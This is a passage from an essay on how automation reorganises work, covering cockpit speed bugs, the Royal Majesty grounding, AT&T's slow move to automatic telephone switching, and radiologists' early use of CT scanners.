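The landing procedure Hutchins describes works, but crews have made errors when copying numbers for take-off, where the speeds also depend on weight. If the crew uses a weight that is too low, the speeds will also be too low, and the pilot may raise the nose before the wings can lift the aircraft, causing the tail to hit the runway. Slides on the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's website describe the procedure involved in one such tail strike. The pilots enter the take-off weight and airport data into a tablet, which calculates the speeds, flap setting and thrust. They then type the results into the flight computer, which holds a separately entered weight and calculates its own, rougher take-off speeds.

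The crew therefore has two calculations to compare. But if someone types the wrong weight into the tablet, it gives the speeds for that weight, and the pilots can copy them correctly and read them back to each other without noticing the error. With the tablet, the crew no longer risks an arithmetic slip, but they still have to type in the weight and judge whether an answer they didn't work out is plausible. Pilots who looked speeds up in a table at least saw the speeds for neighbouring weights.

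Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, look to pilots' habits for the source of errors. They recorded pilots in simulators and had some of them watch the recordings and explain what they had been doing. They argue that a considerable part of flying consists of "kinetic melodies", practised sequences in which each movement leads to the next. These habits become visible when pilots fly more than one type of aircraft, because one cockpit can trigger a sequence that belongs to another. They think Hutchins's account of the speeds is incomplete because it omits these bodily habits.

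Their criticism seems fair, and it strengthens the case that operations depend on the arrangement. A pilot who moves to another aircraft has the same licence, the same goal and much the same tasks, but may reach for something that isn't there. Pilots who switch between aircraft types are an extreme case, since someone who stays with one new cockpit can build new habits for it. This suggests that automating work would lead to a period of extra errors and retraining, which could delay the savings without reducing them in the end.

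### Whether the cockpit itself remembers

Hutchins means the title of his paper literally. People in the cockpit create a record of the speeds, keep it, and use it later to organise what they do, and he calls that process the cockpit's memory. He suspects that the pilots also remember the speeds in the ordinary sense, but he can't tell how well or for how long. His evidence shows that they don't need to remember the numbers, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

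The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a related idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argued that we should count a process outside the head as part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook where other people would recall it. A pilot's speed card looks like a similar case.

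Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can causally affect a process without being part of it. A kidney can't filter blood unless the heart pumps it there, but the heart doesn't filter it. Likewise, the card may affect what a pilot thinks without being part of the thinking. They also hold that real thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't come from convention, whereas a marker at 177 knots has meaning only because pilots give it one. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, reports that they would class Hutchins's work as a theory of "naturally occurring computation". On their view, cognition happens only in brains, though it could have been otherwise.

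Robert Rupert argues that tools support thinking without being part of it. He agrees that psychologists can't understand how people think without studying how they use their surroundings. But he points out that notebooks lack many features of human memory, such as the way old memories interfere with new ones, so a single science of both could explain little about either. The cockpit is a good example of this difference. Crews rely on a printed card because its numbers don't fade or get mixed up with those from the previous flight.

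Clark has answers to both objections. He claims that a notebook can be part of a system that thinks without itself thinking, just as a single brain cell can. He also considers Rupert's standard too specific to humans, since an alien could remember things without sharing the quirks of our memory. These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle the case of the cockpit. As Blomberg points out, Clark's extended mind still centres on one organism, such as Otto, while a crew has no single person at the centre. Blomberg doubts that the arguments for extended minds also apply to whole groups and their equipment. He thinks Hutchins also has to claim that such a group has some kind of agency of its own, which is contentious.

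Hutchins replies that the boundary of a cognitive system lies where the flow of information drops off, not at the skin or skull. A sailor taking a bearing therefore forms one system with the scale in front of him while he reads it. Hutchins also argues that groups passing written symbols around literally compute by manipulating symbols, and that psychologists borrowed this description for the individual mind. But this argument establishes only that the cockpit computes, which Adams and Aizawa already accept. Hutchins later proposed that researchers turn from single examples of extended minds to the cultural ecosystems people think in, which leaves the question of boundaries unsettled.

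Reviewing Hutchins from opposite positions, Button wants him to drop the talk of computing, while Latour wants him to locate even more of the thinking in the world. Other critics complain that the theory denies people's humanity by describing people and objects in the same terms. Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, rejects this complaint and compares theories to dark glasses, which sharpen the contrast of some things while others fade. On that view, whether the cockpit truly remembers matters less than whether describing it that way helps an observer notice things like the width of the orange marker.

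The argument about automation requires only that each pilot's work depends on the rest of the cockpit, whether or not the cockpit itself remembers anything. The critics accept this dependence. Without the markers on the dial, the pilots would have to recall and compare numbers during a busy approach. Rupert's position requires this dependence, because a a support that made no difference to the user's work wouldn't be a support. Adams and Aizawa's objection starts from a causal connection between the person and the tool. Someone who is certain that only brains can remember can therefore still accept that a new instrument changes the pilots' work.

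This dependence doesn't protect anyone's job, however. Halverson notes that the systems studied in distributed cognition usually include people but don't have to. The theory can describe how the speeds get from a weight display to the wings equally well whether a pilot, a card or a computer handles each stage. Airliners such as the 727 had a flight engineer as a third crew member, but later designs did not. The pilots' work changed, as Hutchins would expect, and the flight engineer's job largely disappeared from new aircraft.

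### Generative AI as a model of the pilot's mind

A speed marker stays where someone puts it. Computers reorganise people's work as other tools do, but *Cognitive Artifacts* points out that they may also mimic some of what human minds do. When that entry appeared in 1999, few computers did this in a way that resembled a person talking or reading. Generative AI does, and Hutchins has taken an interest in it, mainly as a way to describe people.

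He went to the Paris Institute for Advanced Study in May 2024 for a month's writing residency. According to Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins*, he planned to study what happens outside a person, what happens inside, and how the two interact, all at the same time. For the inside, he proposed replacing the older model of the mind as a machine that manipulates symbols by rules with one based on the architecture of generative AI. He also wanted to emphasise how culture shapes both sides. Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, the announcement of his talk there, acknowledges that none of these ideas is new and presents their combination as the contribution.

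The proposal fits Hutchins's earlier work. In the 1995 paper he traced a speed in detail from card to voice to dial, but he had to leave open what the pilots' memories did with it. A model that learns patterns from examples might be a better guess than explicit rules at how a pilot comes to see regions on an unlabelled dial. Even if it were, that wouldn't mean the model could do the pilot's job, since a good model of one part of a system can leave out what the other parts supply. Hutchins does not appear to have published an essay from the residency.

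## The Royal Majesty: a ship's bridge after automation

The Palau's crew knew when their gyrocompass failed and changed how they worked, but the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost their satellite signal in June 1995 and carried on for more than a day without noticing. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

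The fullest record is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). In *On Your Watch* (2002), Lützhöft and Dekker go through the same events from the crew's side and ask why each decision made sense to the person who made it.

### From a loose cable to a shoal

The Royal Majesty entered service in 1992 with an integrated bridge system, which gathers the readings of separate instruments at one console. A GPS receiver used satellite signals to calculate the ship's position to within 100 metres. An autopilot used that position to follow a programmed route, correcting for wind and current, and a map on the radar screen showed the ship moving along it.

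The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found nothing wrong. About an hour later, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose from its connector on the roof of the bridge. The cable lay in the open, where people could trip over it, and painters had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB couldn't establish what pulled it loose. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that somebody may have stumbled on it while lowering flags after departure, which would fit the timing.

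Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which meant adding the movement measured by the ship's compass and speed log to the last known position. The switch set off one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, and the letters DR and SOL appeared on the receiver's small screen. The installer could have connected the receiver to a loud external alarm, but hadn't.

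The autopilot kept steering by the estimates. Every message from the receiver was labeled as coming from a GPS device, even during dead reckoning. The industry standard for such messages had no agreed way to report that a GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, so Raytheon, which made the receiver, used a separate marker that changed from "valid" to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop sending, so its engineers hadn't programmed the autopilot to read the marker.

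The bridge did have a safeguard. The autopilot made its own estimate of where the ship should be, compared it with the receiver's position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But it started each new estimate from the last position it had accepted from the receiver. Let R be the receiver's position, A the autopilot's estimate, and v the movement that the compass and speed log report between one comparison and the next. In dead reckoning,

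$$R_{n+1} = R_n + v_n \qquad A_{n+1} = R_n + v_n$$

so the difference between them is always zero. The ship's true position, P, also moved by a drift, d, caused by wind and current:

$$P_{n+1} = P_n + v_n + d_n$$

Neither of the positions that the autopilot compared included the ship's drift. The ship went 17 miles off its route in about 33 hours, an average drift of about half a knot. At that rate, the difference from the true position would have passed the 200-metre limit in about a quarter of an hour. Comparing the MD-80's two airspeed dials would likewise have missed an error if the pilots had set both from the wrong card.

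The officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the console. A second receiver nearby, for the land-based radio system Loran-C, gave the correct position where the ship grounded. Two officers said they had compared the receivers during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately doing so.

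On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. A buoy appeared on the radar at about the right time, distance and direction. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he took it for the one he expected. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west-south-west, which marked a wreck.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. The master asked him twice whether he had seen the second buoy in the lane, and he said he had, although he hadn't. He later explained that he had checked the GPS, that the ship was on track, and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship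 ran aground at 22:25.

### What replaced the bearings and the pencil lines

The goal on the Royal Majesty's bridge was still to know the ship's position and keep clear of the shoals, but hardly any of the operations matched those of the Palau's harbour team.

| Step | Team using landmarks | Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Bearing takers sight three landmarks | Receiver calculates latitude and longitude |
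| Recording | Recorder repeats the bearings and logs them | Officer reads two figures off a screen |
| Charting | Plotter draws three lines | Officer marks a point every hour, and the console shows the ship's place continuously |
| Allowing for drift | Plotter compares the fix with the projected position | Autopilot corrects the course, if it has satellite data |
| Noticing a bad position | The triangle between the lines grows | Officer has to consult another source |

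The last row matters most. The third line gave the Palau's team a check as a by-product of finding the position. Latitude and longitude include no extra figure to check them against, so they always give a single point, even when they are wrong by 17 miles. On the Royal Majesty, an officer had to decide to check the position and then take the time to do it.

The comparison with Loran-C was also harder than it sounds. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the officers had two sets of coordinates and would have had to plot both to see what a difference between them meant. The lookouts were doing something close to a bearing taker's work, since they were looking at the coast itself. But a bearing taker's observation was used directly to fix the ship's position, whereas the lookouts reported to an officer who already had a position without their help.

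Some of the officers' operations were new. The crew had to set the depth alarm for the open sea after leaving harbour. On this voyage somebody had left it at zero, and the NTSB estimates that at the usual setting of three metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers also had to know which mode the equipment was in. A mode is a state that changes how a device treats the same input or produces the same kind of output. Lützhöft and Dekker, following the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, define mode awareness as the ability to follow what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

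*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes the usual mode error as an action that would have been right if the device had been in another mode. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that behaves differently in each mode. The Royal Majesty's case was slightly different because nobody had given the receiver a command. The receiver changed mode by itself, and the officers kept reading its figures as satellite positions.

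They had some reason to. Before the company moved the antenna in February 1995, the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the signal for a few minutes. The map then jumped on the radar screen, which the crew called "chopping", and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers had found by trial and error that the map stayed usable if they changed the autopilot's mode before acknowledging the alarm. They had therefore learned to expect a jumping map and a loud alarm when the GPS data was bad. But after the cable came loose, the estimated position moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. Moving the antenna had cured most of the chopping, but Lützhöft and Dekker argue that it also created another way for an accident to happen.

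The NTSB blamed the officers for relying too much on the automation, and also blamed the company's training and the design of the bridge. Lützhöft and Dekker object to the NTSB's reference to missed opportunities. They argue that the letters DR were available on the screen but hardly observable. An officer who went to the receiver to read a position would see one, with the letters DR about a sixth the size of the position figures. The receiver was behind a curtain at the back of the bridge.

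That is persuasive for the long ocean passage, but less so for the last hour or so, when the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. They suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had passed its position. Perhaps so, but the master was asking for evidence independent of the machine, and the officer gave him the machine's own position as if it were a sighting.

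### The substitution assumption

Engineers had good reason to see the receiver as a replacement for the people who took fixes. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing humans and machines function by function and assigning each function to whichever did it better. His successors called the result a MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that such lists depend on a substitution principle, the idea that people and machines are interchangeable parts and that a new device will have only the effects its designers intended. This reference calls it the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can take over one operation and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

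According to Hollnagel and Dekker, parts are interchangeable if they don't interact and don't wear appreciably. A recorder who swaps a pencil for a pen nearly meets this condition. Replacing three bearings with a pair of coordinates doesn't, because the plotter used each bearing to check the others as well as to find the ship's position.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, go further and reject the whole method of allocating work by lists. They say that automation's real effects are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines. *How Practitioners Adapt to Clumsy Technology*, another chapter of *Behind Human Error*, similarly criticizes designers who expect a new tool to help people do the same activities better, when it actually changes how they work.

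This seems right as a guide to designing a ship's bridge, but "qualitative" can mislead as a claim about employment, because automation also changes how much labour is needed. Someone who predicted in 1980 that a satellite receiver would do away with taking bearings on a ship like this would have been right about both the operation and the labour saved. They would have been wrong only if they assumed that the officer's remaining duties would stay the same.

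### Bainbridge on the work that is left

The classic account of those remaining duties, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates the Royal Majesty. It describes designers who regarded plant operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. Operators kept whatever tasks the designers couldn't think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that the designers had given little thought to supporting. Operators also had to monitor a system installed because it did the job better than they could.

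Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but, she observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The Royal Majesty's officers did almost exactly this when they plotted their hourly positions. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the problem is beyond control, and she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

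Experiments fit Bainbridge's account. Wickens and Kessel found that people were better at detecting failures in a system they were controlling by hand than in one they were only monitoring, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies, the loss of skill, doesn't explain the Royal Majesty's grounding. An operator who only monitors gets out of practice, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. But the Royal Majesty's master and chief officer had spent years on passenger ships built in the 1950s, and all the officers had been to sea on ships without an integrated bridge. They presumably knew how to check a position by other means, but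 they had no sign that they needed to.

NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes an accident on another cruise ship, where skill mattered more. In July 2006, off Florida, the captain and his deputy gave the ship's navigation system settings that didn't suit the sea. The ship began to wander, and they raised the limit on its steering, partly to silence the alarms, which allowed even larger turns. Then they left the bridge. The second officer saw the turns growing, followed the usual advice by switching to manual steering, and made them worse. The ship leaned over by 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Strauch points out that Bainbridge had described this pattern, in which someone takes over, sets the process swinging, and can't tell whether the fault lies in the machine or in his own corrections. So "take over if in doubt" is not a sufficient procedure, although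 it would have been much better than what the crew did on the Royal Majesty.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training. The Royal Majesty's owner didn't buy the classroom and simulator courses that the autopilot's manufacturer sold, and no international rule required it to. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and trained on the job for three weeks while carrying out his other duties.

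### Fewer people on the bridge

One grounding can't show whether electronic navigation does more harm than good. The Royal Majesty's receiver had worked reliably for about three years before the cable came loose, and ships ran aground with manual methods too. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian classification society that set technical standards for ships, began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because so many groundings and collisions resulted from human error. The NTSB quotes a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35, but the study looked only at accidents, so it can't show how many the same equipment prevented. Dead reckoning itself wasn't to blame for the grounding. Sailors have long relied on it, and a navigator who knew that the position was an estimate would have searched harder for the buoy.

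GPS reduces the labour of navigation by giving a position continuously, in any weather and out of sight of land, without anyone taking bearings or drawing lines. On the Royal Majesty, the officer of the watch could do most of the essential navigation from a seat at the console. One navigator had always been enough on the open sea, so the new equipment mostly saved time on each fix there. Near land, where manual fixes took a team like the Palau's, it could reduce the number of people needed.

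Shipowners wanted to save more. In 1985, German researchers and shipping companies put into service a prototype ship that one person could navigate by day or night. The classification society Germanischer Lloyd published rules for one-person bridges in 1991, and the American Bureau of Shipping issued guidelines the next year. A European research project was called Advanced Technology to Optimize Manpower Onboard Ships. The NTSB explains that a one-person watch was meant to cut costs by removing the lookout. The Royal Majesty had three officers and six seamen for its watches, so switching fully to one-person watches would have removed six of the nine posts. These programmes show what owners were aiming for, but not how many posts disappeared.

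The lookouts were the people on the bridge who saw the lights and the breaking water. That is a reason to keep them, but their presence didn't save the ship. The NTSB asked for better training and stricter watchkeeping, but it didn't ask the company to bring back bearing takers. It asked manufacturers for alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and for systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and warn of any discrepancy. It thought an automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the accident.

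Lützhöft and Dekker say flatly that adding automation to reduce human weakness doesn't work. An automatic comparison would add automation, but it would also restore something like the third bearing line. An alarm of this kind would even fit their own proposals, which are to make machines' activities easier to see. The disagreement is partly about what role the person should have. STN Atlas acknowledged in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in watching a faultless system, and proposed automating the supervision as well in the next stage of development.

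Checking by hand adds work, which explains why owners prefer to avoid it. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. An officer who verified every satellite position with landmarks would likewise be doing the old job as well as the new one. Programmers who check AI-written code can face a similar choice. If checking takes as long as the original work, the owner saves no labour. Skipping the checks does save labour, but an error can then spread far before anyone finds it.

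Bainbridge expected that automated systems would always involve people substantially, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. A ship with one officer on the bridge fits that prediction as well as a ship with ten. The need for new skills didn't delay the equipment's use either. The Royal Majesty sailed with its integrated bridge several years before an international performance standard for such systems was expected, and its officers learned the equipment while using it. The operations on its bridge changed much as Hutchins would expect, and finding the ship's position took fewer people than it had with landmarks and a chart.

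## Telephone operators and the slow adoption of automatic switching

AT&T had much more trouble replacing its telephone operators than the Royal Majesty's owner had installing a satellite receiver, which the officers could learn to use at sea. AT&T and its regional subsidiaries formed the Bell System, which ran most American telephones for much of the twentieth century. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch for connecting telephone calls in 1889, but AT&T did not convert its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, until June 1978.

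Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, use company records, old newspapers and census returns to explain why AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switching. It seems the company should have moved quickly, since it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew a lot about the technology. It also had a large wage bill to cut, because operators made up over half of its workforce by the 1920s.

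### What operators did, and what relied on them

An exchange was the office where a neighbourhood's telephone lines met, typically up to 10,000 lines. When a caller lifted the handset, a lamp lit on a switchboard, and an "A" operator plugged in and asked for the number. Sometimes she could connect the call herself, but more often she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. A "tandem" operator might first have to find a line to another exchange. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

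The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket the company used to bill the customer. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls, or helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line. AT&T's 1917 occupational classification includes quoting rates, directory work and "trouble work" among operators' duties. A reader of that list could have identified connecting calls as work for a machine, but would have learned little about how much of the company relied on a person doing it.

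In Feigenbaum and Gross's map of AT&T's activities and the links between them, call switching has more links than any other activity. Telephones had no dials because callers spoke their requests. Directories listed large-city numbers as an exchange name and four digits, which callers could easily say but couldn't enter on a dial with only numerals. Regulators approved prices based on costs, and operators' wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls. Callers who didn't know how to reach someone, or who needed help in an emergency, relied on an operator answering every call.

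### The thirty years before AT&T's first dial telephones

Small independent companies bought Strowger's switches first, especially for rural exchanges that couldn't easily staff a switchboard round the clock. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. Its operators were already fast and accurate, and the machines took about another decade to match them, which explains much of the early delay. AT&T began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

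But AT&T also had to change many other things before a good switch was useful. To solve the numbering problem, for example, the company printed letters beside the numerals on the dial so that callers could enter the first three letters of the exchange's name. To reach Main 2345, a caller would dial M, A and I (6, 2 and 4), then 2345. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without the letters.

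Exchanges also had to work with one another. A city couldn't convert all its exchanges in one night, so a caller with a dial might want to call someone whose exchange still had operators, or the reverse. AT&T needed semi-mechanical switchboards to connect the two kinds. Within each exchange, it had to rewire the building or put up a new one, find other ways to monitor calls and help callers, hire people to maintain the machines, and keep temporary operators for the last months before the changeover. It also had to redo its accounts and ask regulators to approve new rates. Preparing one exchange usually took two to three years, although the changeover took only minutes.

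Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T was slow to automate because call switching was linked to work that other people did. They reject the simpler explanation that operators did a bundle of tasks and AT&T couldn't automate one without the others, because when an exchange switched over, the company gave the leftover tasks to other workers without much difficulty. Their evidence for the links comes from company documents, and they don't measure how many years of delay each link caused. The documents are good evidence that the adjustments were necessary, but not of how much sooner AT&T would have moved if it had needed only a better machine.

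### Dialling as work for the customer

Automatic switching left callers to do some of the work operators had done to connect a local call. Callers now had to find the full number, turn the exchange's name into digits, dial correctly and start again if they made a mistake. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, an earlier draft of the same study, quote AT&T's early worry about putting "a complicated system under the control of the subscriber" with no skilled operator to supervise.

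AT&T taught people to dial through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some customers were annoyed at having to place their own calls, and some may have hired secretaries to do it. Across the whole system of callers, exchanges and equipment, a machine took over part of the work of connecting local calls and the public did the rest without pay. This division would not show in a list of the operator's tasks, where connecting local calls would count as work that a machine took over. Dialling took only seconds per call, so moving it to customers saved AT&T far more labour than it added for any one caller.

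### Why small towns waited

By 1930, 32% of Bell telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. The remaining 40% took nearly four more decades. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this long tail mainly to the size of local markets. With Q subscribers, the number of pairs who might want to talk is

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)}{2}$$

A town with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible pairs, while a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. In a large city, operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass more calls through other exchanges. The paper's model assumes that the cost of manual service rises with the number of pairs. If c is the cost per pair with operators and c′ the cost with machines, an automatic exchange pays for itself when the saving exceeds its fixed cost F:

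$$(c - c')\,\frac{Q^2}{2} > F$$

A town with a tenth of the subscribers saves only a hundredth as much, so it has to wait until the equipment gets much better or cheaper, or until the town grows.

A square law probably overstates the growth, because most pairs of subscribers never call each other. The paper's figures show that the American telephone industry had about 12 employees per million calls in 1917, down from 15.5 in 1902, although the number of telephones had grown fivefold. But the prediction about size holds up well. By 1940, at least one dial exchange was operating in 98% of the sample's 50 largest cities by 1910 population, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it finally switched.

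Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities switched sooner when a larger share of young women already had jobs, a pattern one might expect if a shortage of workers had driven the change. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed installation, but neither lasted long enough to explain why the last cities took so long to switch.

AT&T's monopoly is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay. A company without competitors may feel little pressure to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, because regulators limited its return on capital and it could use the expense to justify higher rates. They add that other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so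 the comparison can't show how fast competing companies would have moved. The independents' early purchases suggest that at least some small exchanges could have switched sooner if their owners had wanted round-the-clock service badly enough.

### What happened when a city switched

The slow spread let Feigenbaum and Gross measure what automation did to workers, because similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill city ten miles away, waited until 1939. For *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date these changeovers and matched the dates to the censuses of 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Cities of that size usually converted all at once.

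The method compares the change in cities that switched with the change over the same years in cities that hadn't. Suppose operators fell from 3% to 1% of young working women in a city that switched, and from 3% to 2.5% in similar cities that didn't. The estimated effect of the switch would be a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

Feigenbaum and Gross focus on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. They report that the number of operators in this group dropped immediately by 50% to 80%. The lower end of that range may be safer. In the company study, they describe the drop among female operators of all ages as nearly 50%, but their estimate is logarithmic and converts to a drop of about 36%. The same conversion gives about 41% for those aged 16 to 25. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and this harder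 work went to older and more experienced women.

The numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers in the local telephone industry each rose by between 7% and 14%. But they started from small numbers, and the industry's total workforce in these cities still fell by about 23%. The reorganised exchange created work mostly for technicians, who tended to be men, so it offered little to the women who lost their switchboard jobs.

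### The women already employed and those who came later

Historians have trouble following women from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by using family trees that users of the genealogy site FamilySearch had linked to census records. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

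Operators whose city adopted automatic switching were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Few found other jobs in the industry. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all than similar operators in cities that hadn't switched. Those who still worked had moved into occupations whose typical pay was about 5% lower, on average, than in their counterparts' occupations. In a 1933 government survey of two cities, 18 of 78 operators who lost their jobs were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries, although many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

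Women who reached working age after the switch fared better. Their employment rate didn't measurably change, even though a common first job had largely disappeared. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers such as doctors and lawyers may already have wanted stenographers but couldn't compete with the telephone company for them.

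The finding of no effect is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise. The lost operator jobs amounted to about 0.7% of all young women in the group, slightly less than the margin of error on the employment rate, so the data can't firmly rule out that nothing replaced those jobs. The wage data are also too rough to rule out a change of 10% in either direction. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. New work seems to have depended on other local employers wanting to hire, and reorganising the telephone exchange did little to create that demand.

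### Delay without prevention

AT&T's engineers estimated in 1917 that automatic switching would cut the number of operators needed in large cities by 70% to 80%. This task-list forecast was roughly right about the direction and scale of what followed in local service. Timing was much harder to predict. A forecaster in 1890 who knew about Strowger's switch could have correctly identified which operation would be automated and still been wrong by thirty years about when AT&T would begin. In 1940, Rose Sullivan warned a Congressional hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but complete mechanisation took another 38 years.

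National job counts could have misled someone into thinking that the machines were no threat to operators. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the growth of the network added jobs faster than dial service removed them. Yet young women in city after city were already losing that line of work, and by 1940 the total had fallen to about 153,000. The links between call switching and the rest of the business, along with immature machines and the poor economics of small exchanges, helped delay displacement for decades but did not prevent it.

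Feigenbaum and Gross studied a mechanical switch, so applying their findings to AI requires inference. They distinguish technologies that fit into an existing process from those that require a new system around them. AT&T's switch couldn't process a spoken request, so the company had to put a dial on every telephone and change the numbers. An AI agent that can read the screens and documents a clerk already uses may not need such changes. Copying software to another office is also cheaper than installing switches in another town, so small employers might not have to wait as long as small exchanges did. But some of AT&T's obstacles had little to do with equipment. A company that uses AI may still need a regulator's approval, someone to help when the system fails, and customers willing to deal with it. These could plausibly delay adoption for years, though a delay of nine decades seems unlikely.

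## Radiologists and machines that read scans

AT&T's switch largely determined what people still had to do, since a caller with a dial had to dial. Other machines leave the division of work more open. In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the sociologist Stephen Barley compared two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. Both had installed the same kind of CT scanner, a machine that uses X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sections of the body. In both, technologists operated the scanner and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted the images, but the two groups came to share decisions about scanning differently at each hospital.

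Barley shadowed both groups before the scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards, as Black, Carlile and Repenning recount in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004). He sorted their conversations into recurring patterns, which he called scripts, and charted the share of decisions about running the scanner that the doctors made.

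Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who had used CT before, plus two who hadn't. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience started taking turns in the unit. The technologists ended up teaching these doctors while trying not to show it, and some doctors asked them what a scan showed. The doctors also blamed them for faults in the equipment. To avoid such encounters, the radiologists withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions themselves.

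At Urban, the doctors had the experience with CT. The hospital recruited a radiologist who knew the technology, paired him with one who had kept up with the research, and gave them eight technologists trained on other machines. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves, and took over the controls. The technologists could see no method to learn, so they kept asking what to do, which convinced the doctors that the technologists weren't trying. After four weeks the doctors stayed away to make the technologists more independent, but the technologists brought their questions to the doctors' office, and two weeks later the doctors returned. The technologists began to make a noticeable share of the decisions only after the hospital had moved four of them elsewhere and inexperienced radiologists had rotated in. Even then, doctors stayed to guide the scanning.

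A list of tasks or a description of the scanner would have been the same for both hospitals. Someone who knew which staff had used CT before could have better guessed how the hospitals would differ, although with only two hospitals it's hard to separate the effects of experience from those of personality. Black and colleagues turned Barley's observations into a simulation, in which a hospital benefits from the scanner soonest when neither group knows much more than the other. This is a plausible reading of his two cases, but the simulation can't test it independently because it was built from them.

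In Barley's account, the scanner produced new images that radiologists still had to interpret, and nobody lost their occupation to it. A machine that interprets scans threatens radiologists' jobs more directly.

### The 2016 forecast

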